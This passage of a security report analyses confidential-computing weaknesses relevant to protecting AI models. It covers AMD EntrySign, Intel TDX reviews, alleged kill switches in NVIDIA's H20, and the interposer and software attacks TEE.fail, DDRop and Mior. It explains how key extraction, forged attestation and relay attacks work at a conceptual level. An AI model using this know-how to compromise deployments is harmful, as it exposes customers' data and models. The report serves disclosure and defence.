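SecurityWeek gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2, lower than the scores of the worst TDX flaws. An attacker needs administrator privileges on the server to exploit it. On an ordinary server, this requirement limits the damage because an administrator can usually read everything anyway. But a confidential VM is supposed to keep the administrator out, and malicious microcode could defeat that protection.

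Google's first advisory, which Openwall reproduces, listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected, and Ubuntu's later notice added Zen 5. AMD began selling Zen processors in 2017, so the EntrySign flaw went undisclosed for about eight years. The affected chips include the third-generation EPYC, whose Secure Processor Google had reviewed in 2022. That review focused on the Secure Processor's firmware, while the flaw was in the CPU's microcode loader.

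AMD's fix is new microcode that blocks malicious updates. Ubuntu warns that a complete fix requires new BIOS firmware from the server's manufacturer, not just an operating-system update. Customers have to rely on the provider to install the fix, but they can check for it through attestation, which on some platforms requires an additional SEV firmware update. AMD also ties the key that signs attestation reports to the firmware's version, and older versions cannot derive the keys of newer ones. This should prevent a host without the update from appearing fixed in attestation.

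A participant in the Openwall discussion complained that the vendor had been "excruciating to deal with" and that they had only just been allowed to see the patch. Red Hat ships microcode as part of its Linux system, but says in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has very little or no visibility into such files and mostly just passes them on.

### What an invited review can settle

Source code lets a reviewer find flaws that are hard to see from outside. The TDX import flaw depended on the order in which two functions changed their records, and an outsider with only the compiled code would have needed far more work or luck to notice it. Reviewers can also start early enough for flaws to be fixed before any customer depends on the processors, as happened with TDX 1.0. EntrySign was already in millions of AMD processors when it was discovered.

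No review of this kind can show that the remaining code is sound. Two expert teams read the import code for TDX 1.5, and the second still found a way to take over a VM. Either Microsoft's team missed the flaw or Intel introduced it after Microsoft's review, and it is unclear which. Reviews also go out of date quickly. TDX 1.5 added 34,862 lines to the main TDX software after Google approved version 1.0.

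A chip maker decides which of its code outside reviewers may read. Before Intel's TDX starts, a program called MCHECK verifies that the server's memory and processors are set up safely. A flaw in MCHECK could undermine everything that loads later. Intel distributes MCHECK encrypted inside its microcode updates and did not give Google the source for either of its reviews. Microsoft's review also left MCHECK out, so all three teams had to assume that it works. Aktas and colleagues admit that "some aspects of the review are based on trust". Reviewers must also trust Intel's microcode. *CustomProcessingUnit* (2023) points out that confidentiality and encryption keep independent auditors from examining it.

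Reviewers also tend to accept the maker's threat model. Google's AMD review excluded physical attacks, and a physical attack using the DDRop interposer later defeated AMD's memory protection. New software attacks also keep appearing. Uko reports in Tom's Hardware that AMD has patched Zen 3 to Zen 5 processors against one called Fabricked.

Google isn't a neutral reviewer either. It rents out confidential VMs on these processors, and its first TDX review was partly meant to establish that customers and providers could use TDX with confidence. Its first two reports both conclude that the technology meets a "high security bar". Still, Google published enough detail for others to check its findings, and a cloud provider has good reason to want flaws fixed before an attacker finds them. Intel chose the disclosure date for the 2025 findings because cloud providers needed months to test and install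 the update. That seems reasonable, though customers who had live migration enabled meanwhile remained exposed without knowing it.

These reviews were limited, but they go further than anything public on GPUs. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a comparable outside review of the H100's security firmware.

### Published source and independent builds

Publishing source code removes the maker's control over who reviews it and for how long. In *Security through collaboration* (Lagar-Cavilla and Cohen), Google announced the AMD review and said that AMD was working towards open-source security firmware. AMD published the source of its SEV firmware in 2023. Intel released the source of the main TDX software and its loaders after Google's first review.

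Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. According to Valamehr, the TDX 1.5 code that Google reviewed in 2025 was already public. Anyone could have looked for the import flaw, but it took a funded team with suitable hardware to find and report it. Outsiders can also read only what the maker releases. AMD's SEV firmware is separate from the microcode loader, so reading the firmware would not have revealed EntrySign.

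A customer also needs to know that the server runs the published code, since the maker could compile and sign something else, by mistake or on purpose. Reproducible builds address this by fixing the compiler, its settings and incidental details such as dates, so that everyone who compiles the same source gets the same file. CENSUS could check reproducibility for only one of the components it examined. Customers have no source to compile for the H100's firmware.

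CHIPS Alliance publishes the hardware design and code for Caliptra, a root of trust that starts before a chip's other firmware. NVIDIA helped found the project, but the H100 uses NVIDIA's own closed root of trust. If a GPU were built around Caliptra, outsiders could examine how the chip verifies and measures its other firmware. That firmware could still be closed, however, and customers could not easily confirm that the circuits in their chip match the published design.

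The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, has a review scheme for firmware that makers want to keep secret, called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The maker hires a review company that the project has approved and gives it the source code. The reviewer then publishes a short signed report that includes the hash of the firmware it examined. A customer can match that hash with the one in an attestation report to check that a particular server runs the reviewed code, which readers of Google's reviews cannot easily do. The customer still has to trust a reviewer that the maker pays.

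S.A.F.E. would suit GPU firmware because NVIDIA could take part without publishing any source code. But the results NVIDIA's attestation software returns for an H100 do not currently include an outside reviewer's findings.

### Formal proof and cheaper review

A reviewer who finds no flaw may have missed one. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a computer checks each step. The difficulty is choosing the right property. For TDX live migration, a useful one would be that for every state *s* the host can bring about,

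imported(*s*) ⇒ ¬debug(*s*)

meaning that an imported VM never has its debug flag on. Nobody could have proved this about the flawed version, and the failed attempt would probably have exposed the bug. A proof that the code never reads or writes outside its assigned memory would have missed it, because the attack used valid operations in an unexpected order.

Swidowski and colleagues recommend that Intel rewrite its TDX software in a language such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors. That would remove some of the flaws they found, but not the most serious one. They also tried Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code, but the several possible memory errors it flagged were all false alarms, which shows how awkward it can be to apply proof to existing software.

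EntrySign shows how a proof could rest on a false assumption. Engineers could have proved that AMD's loader computes CMAC correctly, compares the result with the signed value and rejects any mismatch. To conclude that nobody can forge microcode, they would also have had to assume that it is practically impossible to construct two files with the same CMAC, which is false when the CMAC key is public. A proof would at least have required someone to write that assumption down, and a cryptographer might then have noticed the mistake. Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works, so they wouldn't cover the voltage faults that Kate used on the GA100.

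The labor required is another obstacle. Formally verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. A maker could limit the work by formally verifying only the most critical few thousand lines of a security processor's code, such as those that check signatures.

AI has reduced the work that ordinary review takes. In the 2025 TDX review, Google used its Gemini model to search 97 functions for places where the processor, running ahead of a safety check, might read private memory and leave traces of it. The search took about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports. The team spent three days removing duplicates and mistakes, which left 16 plausible cases. Intel had already fixed nine of them, two could not be exploited on its hardware, and five were new. The five new cases led to three of the review's five vulnerabilities.

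NVIDIA could use both methods on its own firmware, and it already writes some of it in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof. But outsiders can't repeat those proofs or see which properties they cover. Gemini's search required the source code. To run the same search on the H100's firmware, an independent researcher would first have to get past NVIDIA's encryption.

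## The dispute over hidden controls in NVIDIA's H20 chip

Google's and Microsoft's reviewers were looking for mistakes in AMD's and Intel's code, and they could assume that both companies wanted the mistakes fixed. In 2025 China's government raised a different worry, that NVIDIA's H20 chip contained deliberate functions for tracking it and switching it off from abroad. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100. NVIDIA made it for the Chinese market and gave it less computing power to stay within US export limits.

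### The accusation and the denial

The dispute grew out of proposals in Washington. In early May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had designed chips as a scientist, was planning a bill on AI chip exports. It would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips without a valid export licence from starting up. On 8 May, the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. Eight House members, including Foster, introduced their own version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

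Cotton's bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. The department also had a year to study further controls, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Disabling a smuggled chip would fit that description. The bill did not require or rule out a kill switch, but it required the department to consider whether such methods would create new vulnerabilities.

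The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government allowed H20 sales to China to resume. According to TRT World, the regulator said serious security problems with NVIDIA's chips had come to light. It pointed to the American calls for tracking, and said US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "mature". It told the company to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. Geopolitechs notes that such a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

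NVIDIA replied that its chips have no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to a spokesperson quoted by CTV News. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Brodkin (2025) reported the next day in *Nvidia warns of "disaster" if it has to put kill switch*. In it, he also argues against the American proposals. He writes that a kill switch would be a permanent weakness for attackers to exploit, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government access to users' messages and in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

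Neither side offered technical evidence. In its statement, the regulator named no experts and identified no firmware version, suspicious network message or chip that had stopped working, and it does not appear to have published such details since. Reber writes that product security requires "independent validation", but he names nobody outside NVIDIA who had validated the H20's firmware.

The accusation also did not clearly distinguish between a chip that already contains a hidden shutdown function and one whose maker could add it later. NVIDIA can sign new firmware for the H20, so it very probably could add such a function. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, writes that working prototypes of location verification exist on the H100. Those prototypes make tracking on Hopper chips technically plausible, but they are not evidence that NVIDIA had secretly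 built tracking into the H20.

### Location checks since the summons

In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated software that estimates which country a chip is in (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, The Standard). It would use the GPU's confidential-computing functions and the time messages take to travel between the chip and NVIDIA's servers. Customers would choose whether to install it.

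The principle is simple. A server at a known place sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* between them satisfies

*d* ≤ 100*t* km

If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore 4 milliseconds after the server's request, it must have come from within 400 km. A reply from Beijing, roughly 4,500 km away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so a chip can't seem nearer than it is. Because the chip signs its reply, another computer near the server can't answer on its behalf unless somebody has extracted the chip's key. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since network traffic often takes a roundabout route.

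NVIDIA described the wider product as an optional monitoring service for operators of many GPUs, and repeated that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology", kill switches or back doors. This denial is consistent with offering a location check, because the operator installs the software. NVIDIA has since released the service as Fleet Intelligence. Its announcement describes daily integrity checks but no location check based on delay. The integrity checks work on Blackwell and Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper GPUs such as the H20. Anyone can read the source code of the program that the operator installs, but the firmware that supplies its measurements is closed, and NVIDIA's service decides whether a GPU passes.

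Meanwhile, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the American bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. The case gave the effort new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's text was looser than Cotton's. It would give the Commerce Department a year to act and let it choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of timed signals, according to passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

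The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalls that NVIDIA's representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The company did not respond to requests for comment. Its representatives put nothing in writing, so legislators had to rely on a private conversation to learn what the chips could do.

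In July 2026 legislators moved to add the bill and two other export measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and the House had not voted on it as of that day. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the defence bill's contents. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) says the defence bill would require businesses to track their chips and would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China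 for 18 months.

Critics at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argue that mandatory location checks would make the chips less secure, but software experts cited in The Standard think NVIDIA could build such checks safely. The risk depends largely on the mechanism. A signed reply to a timed message adds fairly little to what attestation already does, whereas an attacker who gained control of a shutdown function could stop whole data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* raises the commercial objection that foreign governments may stop buying chips they regard as tracked. An open tracking requirement would at least give those governments a published rule to examine, which China lacked for the functions it alleged in the H20.

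### What an owner can observe

Laboratory testing of an H20 cannot rule out a hidden function, because the function may run only when triggered. Suppose the firmware behaves normally on every message except one, *x*\*, which shuts the chip down. If *x*\* is a random 128-bit string, a tester who tried a billion strings a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of hitting it. Someone with the source code could find the instructions that check for *x*\*, even if the trigger were a command with NVIDIA's signature, which they could recognise but not forge.

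Network traffic is the most useful thing to watch. A GPU normally has no internet connection of its own, so a report of its location would have to leave through the server's network card or the BMC. The owner can record this traffic on separate equipment that the server's software cannot reach. An unexplained regular connection would deserve investigation. But NVIDIA's attestation and monitoring software contacts the company's servers for legitimate reasons, and the traffic is encrypted. A serial number is only a few bytes long, so it could be sent in that traffic unnoticed.

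The owner could instead disconnect the servers from all outside networks, which would block tracking messages and shutdown commands sent over the internet. It would not block a function triggered by a date, a count of running hours or something in a driver update that a technician brings in on a disk. A licence check of the kind Foster planned would also still work, because the chip would not start without permission and no shutdown command would have to reach it.

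Measurements of power use are weaker evidence. An H20 draws up to several hundred watts, and its consumption varies with its workload. A large hidden computation might noticeably increase power use, but a few instructions waiting for a trigger would add too little to distinguish from normal variation. An owner can also search the circuit board for a radio or examine the chip under a microscope, but taking one chip apart reveals little about what the firmware does on the others.

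The accusation, if true, would therefore be easier to prove than the denial. A single recorded shutdown command, traced to NVIDIA, could be strong evidence for the Chinese regulator's claim, whereas no amount of normal operation could prove that the chip has no hidden controls. China's government has the resources to study the chip closely, and hobbyists with far less money managed to read firmware for NVIDIA's earlier GA100 chip. If the government had found a back door, it would have had a strong motive to publish the proof. Its silence is some evidence in NVIDIA's favour, but a government might also keep such a discovery secret to use it.

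### Why confidential mode does not help

GPU confidential mode protects a customer from the host. A Chinese company that buys H20s owns the host but distrusts the chip. The mode doesn't protect the company from the chip, and it makes the chip harder to inspect because its firewall hides most of the GPU's control registers from the server's owner. The IOMMU is more useful because it can limit which parts of the server's memory the GPU may reach, but it cannot protect data that the owner sends to the GPU for processing.

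Confidential mode also does not protect against the two functions that China alleged, remote shutdown and tracking. Its threat model excludes denial of service, which includes remote shutdown. Attestation makes tracking easier, because an export official could recognise a smuggled chip by the signature on its reports.

A customer may also worry that NVIDIA, or a government with power over it, wants the model itself. In that case, the customer's checks depend on four tasks that NVIDIA performs.

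| NVIDIA's job | What a hostile NVIDIA could do |
|---|---|
| Signing firmware | Sign a version that leaks data or obeys a secret command |
| Putting a private key in each GPU | Keep a copy and sign reports in that GPU's name |
| Running the certificate authority | Certify a key that belongs to no real GPU |
| Publishing reference measurements | List the hash of harmful firmware as approved |

Harmful firmware that NVIDIA had signed and listed as valid would pass every check, so control over signing and listing is enough for an attack. Using a second verifier does not necessarily add an independent check of the GPU. When a customer asks Intel to check the CPU and GPU together, Intel's service examines the CPU's evidence and sends the GPU's report to NVIDIA.

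If NVIDIA had to publish an extra hash to attack one customer, other customers could notice it. NVIDIA could avoid this by using a device key it had retained, or a newly certified one, to run a program that imitates a GPU and signs a report containing the ordinary hash. If the server's operator cooperated by passing the customer's messages to this program, the customer would agree on session keys with it and send it the model.

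### Reasons to trust the maker anyway

NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason not to put hidden controls in the H20. It wanted to sell the chip in China, and Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) said that proof of a back door would deal a huge blow to its business worldwide. This incentive is good evidence of what NVIDIA would choose freely, but it carries less weight if a government orders the company to act and forbids it to tell anyone, or if a single employee or thief gets hold of the signing key.

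The risk of discovery should also deter NVIDIA from adding a back door. Many engineers would have to keep the secret, and customers worldwide can experiment on the chips. But AMD's EntrySign flaw went undisclosed for about eight years without anyone trying to hide it. A careful saboteur could also make a back door look like a mistake. The overflow in the GA100's signed code was presumably an accident, but a programmer who left out the same length check on purpose would have given attackers the same opening. If someone found it, the maker could apologise and release a patch.

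Every chip requires trust in its maker, so refusing to buy from NVIDIA does not remove the problem. A Chinese ministry that replaces its H20s with domestic processors has to trust a Chinese company's firmware. That may be sensible if the ministry fears the US government more than its own, but a hospital in a third country would have no better technical evidence for trusting one product over the other. Published source code and open roots of trust would reduce how much buyers have to trust the maker.

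NVIDIA could also give up sole control of some of the jobs in the table. If its GPUs accepted only firmware signed by both NVIDIA and an independent reviewer in another country, a government would have to compel both organisations to get a harmful version approved. The reviewer would need the source code, and buyers would still have to trust that NVIDIA's circuits check the second signature.

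## When the CPU side fails: TEE.fail and Mior

A host that can read the confidential VM's private memory can steal a customer's model even if the GPU firmware is flawless, because that memory holds the session keys and the weights that the NVIDIA driver has not yet encrypted. If the host can also write to that memory, it can edit the weights before the driver encrypts them. The GPU will accept the edited weights because their authentication tag is valid.

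The confidential VM checks the GPU's identity for the customer, but NVIDIA's published start-up sequence has no step in which the GPU checks the VM. An attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation report can therefore get the customer to send the model to an ordinary VM, without breaking into a confidential one. With each of two attacks, TEE.fail and Mior, researchers extracted secrets from protected memory and forged reports. TEE.fail requires opening the server, while Mior runs entirely in software.

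### What encrypted memory reveals to an interposer

TEE.fail became public on 28 October 2025. The attacker uses an interposer to record the encrypted traffic to a memory module. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer set-up for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They tested the attack on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and AMD's Zen 5 server processors, both of which use DDR5, the current type of server memory.

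The attacker also needs control of the server's software. The interposer could record only one memory channel, but an Intel server needs at least eight memory modules, which together have 16 channels, to enable SGX or TDX. The team therefore modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on the channel they were recording. According to The Hacker News, they also had to slow down the memory bus to suit their old equipment. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* puts it at three.

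The interposer records only ciphertext, which should be useless without the key. The problem is that the encryption is deterministic. Intel and AMD servers encrypt each 16-byte block *P* at address *a* in roughly this way:

*C* = *E*(*K*, *P* ⊕ *T*ₐ) ⊕ *T*ₐ

*T*ₐ is a mask that the CPU computes from the address. It makes the same value encrypt differently at different addresses, which avoids the weakness that exposed NVIDIA's mining-card firmware. But neither the key nor the mask changes while the VM runs, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

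Suppose a hospital's program writes each patient's test result to the same address, and an interposer records four writes:

| Patient | Result written | Ciphertext on the memory bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | 7c 05 e9 … |
| 2 | negative | 7c 05 e9 … |
| 3 | positive | b2 41 6f … |
| 4 | negative | 7c 05 e9 … |

The observer can see that the third patient's result differs from the others. If the observer learns from another source that the first patient tested negative, they know all four results without the key. AES-GCM, which protects the traffic to the GPU, doesn't leak this way because its message number changes with each message.

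A passive interposer works best on data that takes few possible values. Model weights vary so much that it probably could not read many of them this way. Signing keys are more exposed, because of how programs calculate with them. In the common ECDSA method, a program signs a message with hash *z* by choosing a fresh secret number *k* and computing

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *d* is the private key, *r* is another part of the signature, and *n* is a public constant. Someone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange this to get the private key:

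*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *z*) mod *n*

To obtain *r*, the program multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by *k*. To save time, it splits *k* into pieces a few bits long and looks up each piece in a table of precomputed results. With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups. Chuang's team matched the ciphertexts on the bus with those of the table entries to learn which entry the program used in each lookup, and so recovered *k*.

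Changing the ciphertext on every write would prevent this. Intel's SGX for personal computers did so, but it protected at most 512 MB, while the server designs cover up to 1 TB. An eight-byte counter for each 64-byte block, for example, would need an eighth more memory, and the CPU would have to fetch and check the counter as well as the data. Sakurai doesn't expect a robust hardware fix soon, and says in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that Intel discontinued the PC version of SGX partly for performance reasons. Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change the encryption engine in current CPUs. Programs could insert a changing counter into their own sensitive data, as the researchers suggest in a passage quoted under Schneier's post, but a 64-bit counter would fill half of each 128-bit encryption block.

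Software can exploit repeated ciphertexts too. *Heracles* (2025) describes an attack on SEV-SNP where the hypervisor asks the processor to move a VM's encrypted pages to new addresses. The processor re-encrypts each page deterministically, so the hypervisor can compare the resulting ciphertexts. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, an optional feature called ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory. It doesn't stop an interposer, which reads the ciphertext from the bus. Chuang and colleagues used the interposer to extract signing keys from the OpenSSL library inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor. OpenSSL's code takes the same time to run whatever the secret is, but that precaution doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts.

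### Cheaper and more active interposers

Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory came out about a month before TEE.fail. WireTap, by researchers from the same two universities, recorded traffic and extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes. Battering RAM changed the traffic so that two addresses led to the same place in memory. Red Hot Cyber's *With 50 dollars and physical access to the server* (2025) puts the cost of Battering RAM's interposer at under $50. DDRop brought active attacks to DDR5 in September 2026.

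| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Reported cost | Technologies affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under $50 | SGX on servers, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Drops writes | $159 | SGX on servers, TDX, SEV-SNP |

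The DDRop interposer runs at full memory speed, so the server doesn't have to slow down. A person can install it in minutes, and the rest of the attack happens in software. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used the interposer to make a TDX server keep old data where trusted firmware had tried to write empty page-table entries. The old data gave an attacker's VM access to any physical address. They forged the launch measurement of their own malicious VM and, in TDX's default mode, switched a victim's VM into debug mode and copied its memory.

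Intel recommends TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode for memory against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode would have prevented the DDRop attack on the victim's VM but not the forged measurement, because the attacker's VM altered records encrypted under its own key.

### From a stolen key to an unprotected AI service

Intel certifies a provisioning key for each machine. The machine uses this key to certify a second key, which the quoting enclave uses to sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning key from a machine that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the highest status. They could then certify their own signing key and sign any report they liked, on any computer. In one test, they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed as UpToDate.

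CENSUS successfully rebuilt the quoting enclave from source, but that would not expose such a forgery, because an attacker with the provisioning key doesn't need to run the quoting enclave.

The team next attacked two AI applications that relied on Phala Network's dstack, a toolkit for running ordinary packaged applications in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other gave users access to a language model. Both ran with no protection from the host, yet passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a genuine GPU report from a different computer.

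| What the customer checks | Result | What was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| CPU report | Passes | A forgery, signed through a stolen Intel key |
| GPU report | Passes | A genuine report from another computer |
| That both reports concern one machine | Appears to pass | Software whose identity rests on the forged CPU report |

This is a relay attack on the GPU side. A GPU's report identifies the GPU and its firmware, but not the computer using it. The customer relies on trusted software in the confidential VM to link the GPU to the computer, and the forged CPU report makes it look as if this software is running when it isn't. CENSUS's method of linking the two reports would probably not have helped, because it relied on a hash in the CPU report, and anyone who can forge that report can put any hash in it.

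The customer's prompts were on a different machine from the GPU that supplied the report, and the operator could read them there. That GPU may have been working as designed. The experiment did not break the H100's encryption or extract an NVIDIA key.

The other deployments the team examined were cryptocurrency systems. BuilderNet uses TDX to protect a process that orders Ethereum transactions, and handles millions of dollars a month. The team showed that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They ran this test on a non-production instance, according to the Ritual employee's essay. Secret Network shares one master key among all its validators, the computers that process its transactions. The team extracted a private key directly from an SGX enclave and used it to obtain the master key without forging an attestation.

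Such networks are unusually exposed because they often let anyone join with their own server, which an attacker can work on undisturbed at home. None of these tests attacked a server inside a large commercial cloud. TEE.fail also did not extract the keys that AMD processors use to sign attestation reports. SGX and TDX keep their signing keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe the program using them.

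### Fabricked and Mior

Mior, which a team at ETH Zurich made public in November 2026, needs no interposer. *Mior* (2026) describes it as a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. It requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card, which AI servers normally have.

The attack takes place during SEV-SNP startup, when AMD's Secure Processor fills in the Reverse Map Table (RMP). For every memory page, the table lists an owner and the kinds of access that owner is allowed. The RMP is itself stored in main memory, and one of its entries protects it. If that entry is missing, the hypervisor can rewrite the rules that are supposed to restrict its access to memory.

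The Secure Processor's writes reach main memory through the Infinity Fabric, a network inside the chip. Board makers connect different devices to the processor, so AMD leaves part of the network's configuration to the BIOS, even though the BIOS is untrusted in AMD's threat model. The Secure Processor is supposed to detect a dangerous configuration.

The same group had already found a way around that check in *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026). The paper showed that a malicious BIOS could change the routing rules for devices, though not those for main memory. Contrary to AMD's documentation, the network applied the device rules first, even to the Secure Processor's own memory accesses. The BIOS could therefore divert the writes that should have set up the RMP. SEV-SNP still started, even though the table contained only its initial zeros.

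In Mior, the writes go to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls. The researchers believe that the Secure Processor checks the values by reading them back, and the card can return what the processor wrote. Start-up then finishes without an error, but part of the real table remains uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself.

AMD's fix for the malicious PCIe card in Google's 2022 review presumably cannot stop Mior. The fix rejects addresses outside main memory, but Mior uses ordinary memory addresses and changes only how they are routed.

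In the first test of Mior, researchers turned on debugging for a confidential VM that had started with it off. They could then read and change the VM's memory with the Secure Processor's own debugging commands, and this worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they copied a harmless VM's launch measurement into a malicious VM, so the malicious VM's attestation reports described the harmless one. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

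The researchers did not report trying Mior on a GPU workload. But an attacker who can read and write a confidential VM's memory could take its GPU session keys and copy or edit a model on its way to the GPU. The GPU would still pass attestation, because nothing on it would have changed.

The attack requires control of the BIOS, which the cloud provider already has and an outsider might get through the BMC. The researchers stress that they stayed within AMD's threat model.

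### AMD's response and what it leaves open

The group reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware fixes for its third-, fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC server processors, released between 26 November and 15 December 2025. AMD published the notice on 14 April 2026. It rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10, counting a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, which reports that an attacker can both read and change a VM's memory.

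Mior is a separate flaw, so the Fabricked fix does not stop it. The researchers tested it on one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected, but could not change the BIOS on those machines to test them. AMD lists a corrected version of its SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026, and planned to give server makers the wider platform update in December. As with EntrySign, customers depend on the server's maker and the provider for the BIOS update.

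For Fabricked, AMD published the minimum firmware version that customers should look for in an attestation report. That check relies on AMD's version-specific signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that undermines the check on third-generation EPYC (Milan) processors. The attack runs code on the Secure Processor and extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. With the seed, an attacker could presumably produce a valid key for any firmware version, including a fully patched one.

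The ETH Zurich researchers have found a series of flaws in this part of AMD's design. In RMPocalypse, disclosed in October 2025, overwriting eight bytes of the RMP during start-up compromised the whole table. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Microsoft was working on a fix for its own AMD-based confidential computing service. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the Secure Processor write attacker-chosen values. *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack that makes the Secure Processor and the main processor cores read different contents from the same memory. AMD can repair each of these flaws, but customers have little reason to assume that there will be no more after Mior.

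Skyfall, another attack that became public in the same week as Mior, needs only control of the hypervisor. It recovers data that a confidential VM leaves in the processor's cache. A team from ETH Zurich and Google used it to extract a disk-encryption key, although they had changed the test VM's operating system to pause at the right moment. According to the paper *SKYFALL*, the attack can also recover decrypted microcode, so it may help outsiders review code that AMD distributes only in encrypted form.

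No equivalent of Mior has appeared for Intel, but that is little evidence that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine both companies' processors but gave up on Intel because its mechanism for checking the configuration is proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published documentation and some source code, which they could start from.

### Should physical attacks count?

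AMD patched Fabricked and Mior because its threat model includes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS. For TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the attack extends to its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, but also still treats physical attacks as out of scope.

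Schneier disagrees, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against" (secure enclave is another name for these protected environments). It seems odd to exclude attacks that require opening the server if the product is meant to protect customers from the company that runs the server.

Intel and AMD excluded physical attacks before these attacks appeared. Intel (2025) cites a 2021 paper which says that, against physical attackers, its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection". AMD introduced SEV-SNP to defend against replay and similar attacks by a malicious hypervisor, a narrower aim than stopping anyone with access to the memory bus. A commenter on Schneier's post also gives a practical reason for the exclusion, noting that protecting a whole server from physical tampering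 would require the kind of defences found in specialised security modules.

Still, many informed people thought the technology promised more. SecurityWeek described AMD's original SEV as protecting a VM's memory from physical attacks. Wilke (2025), in a doctoral dissertation, wrote that the design "even locks out the infrastructure operator" and that memory encryption prevents physical attacks. Both descriptions come from third parties, so they are better evidence of what customers believed than of what Intel and AMD promised.

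NVIDIA's threat model lists interposers on the CPU's memory bus as covered, but Intel and AMD, which make the CPUs, say such attacks are out of scope. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's documents would reasonably expect protection that none of the three companies provides.

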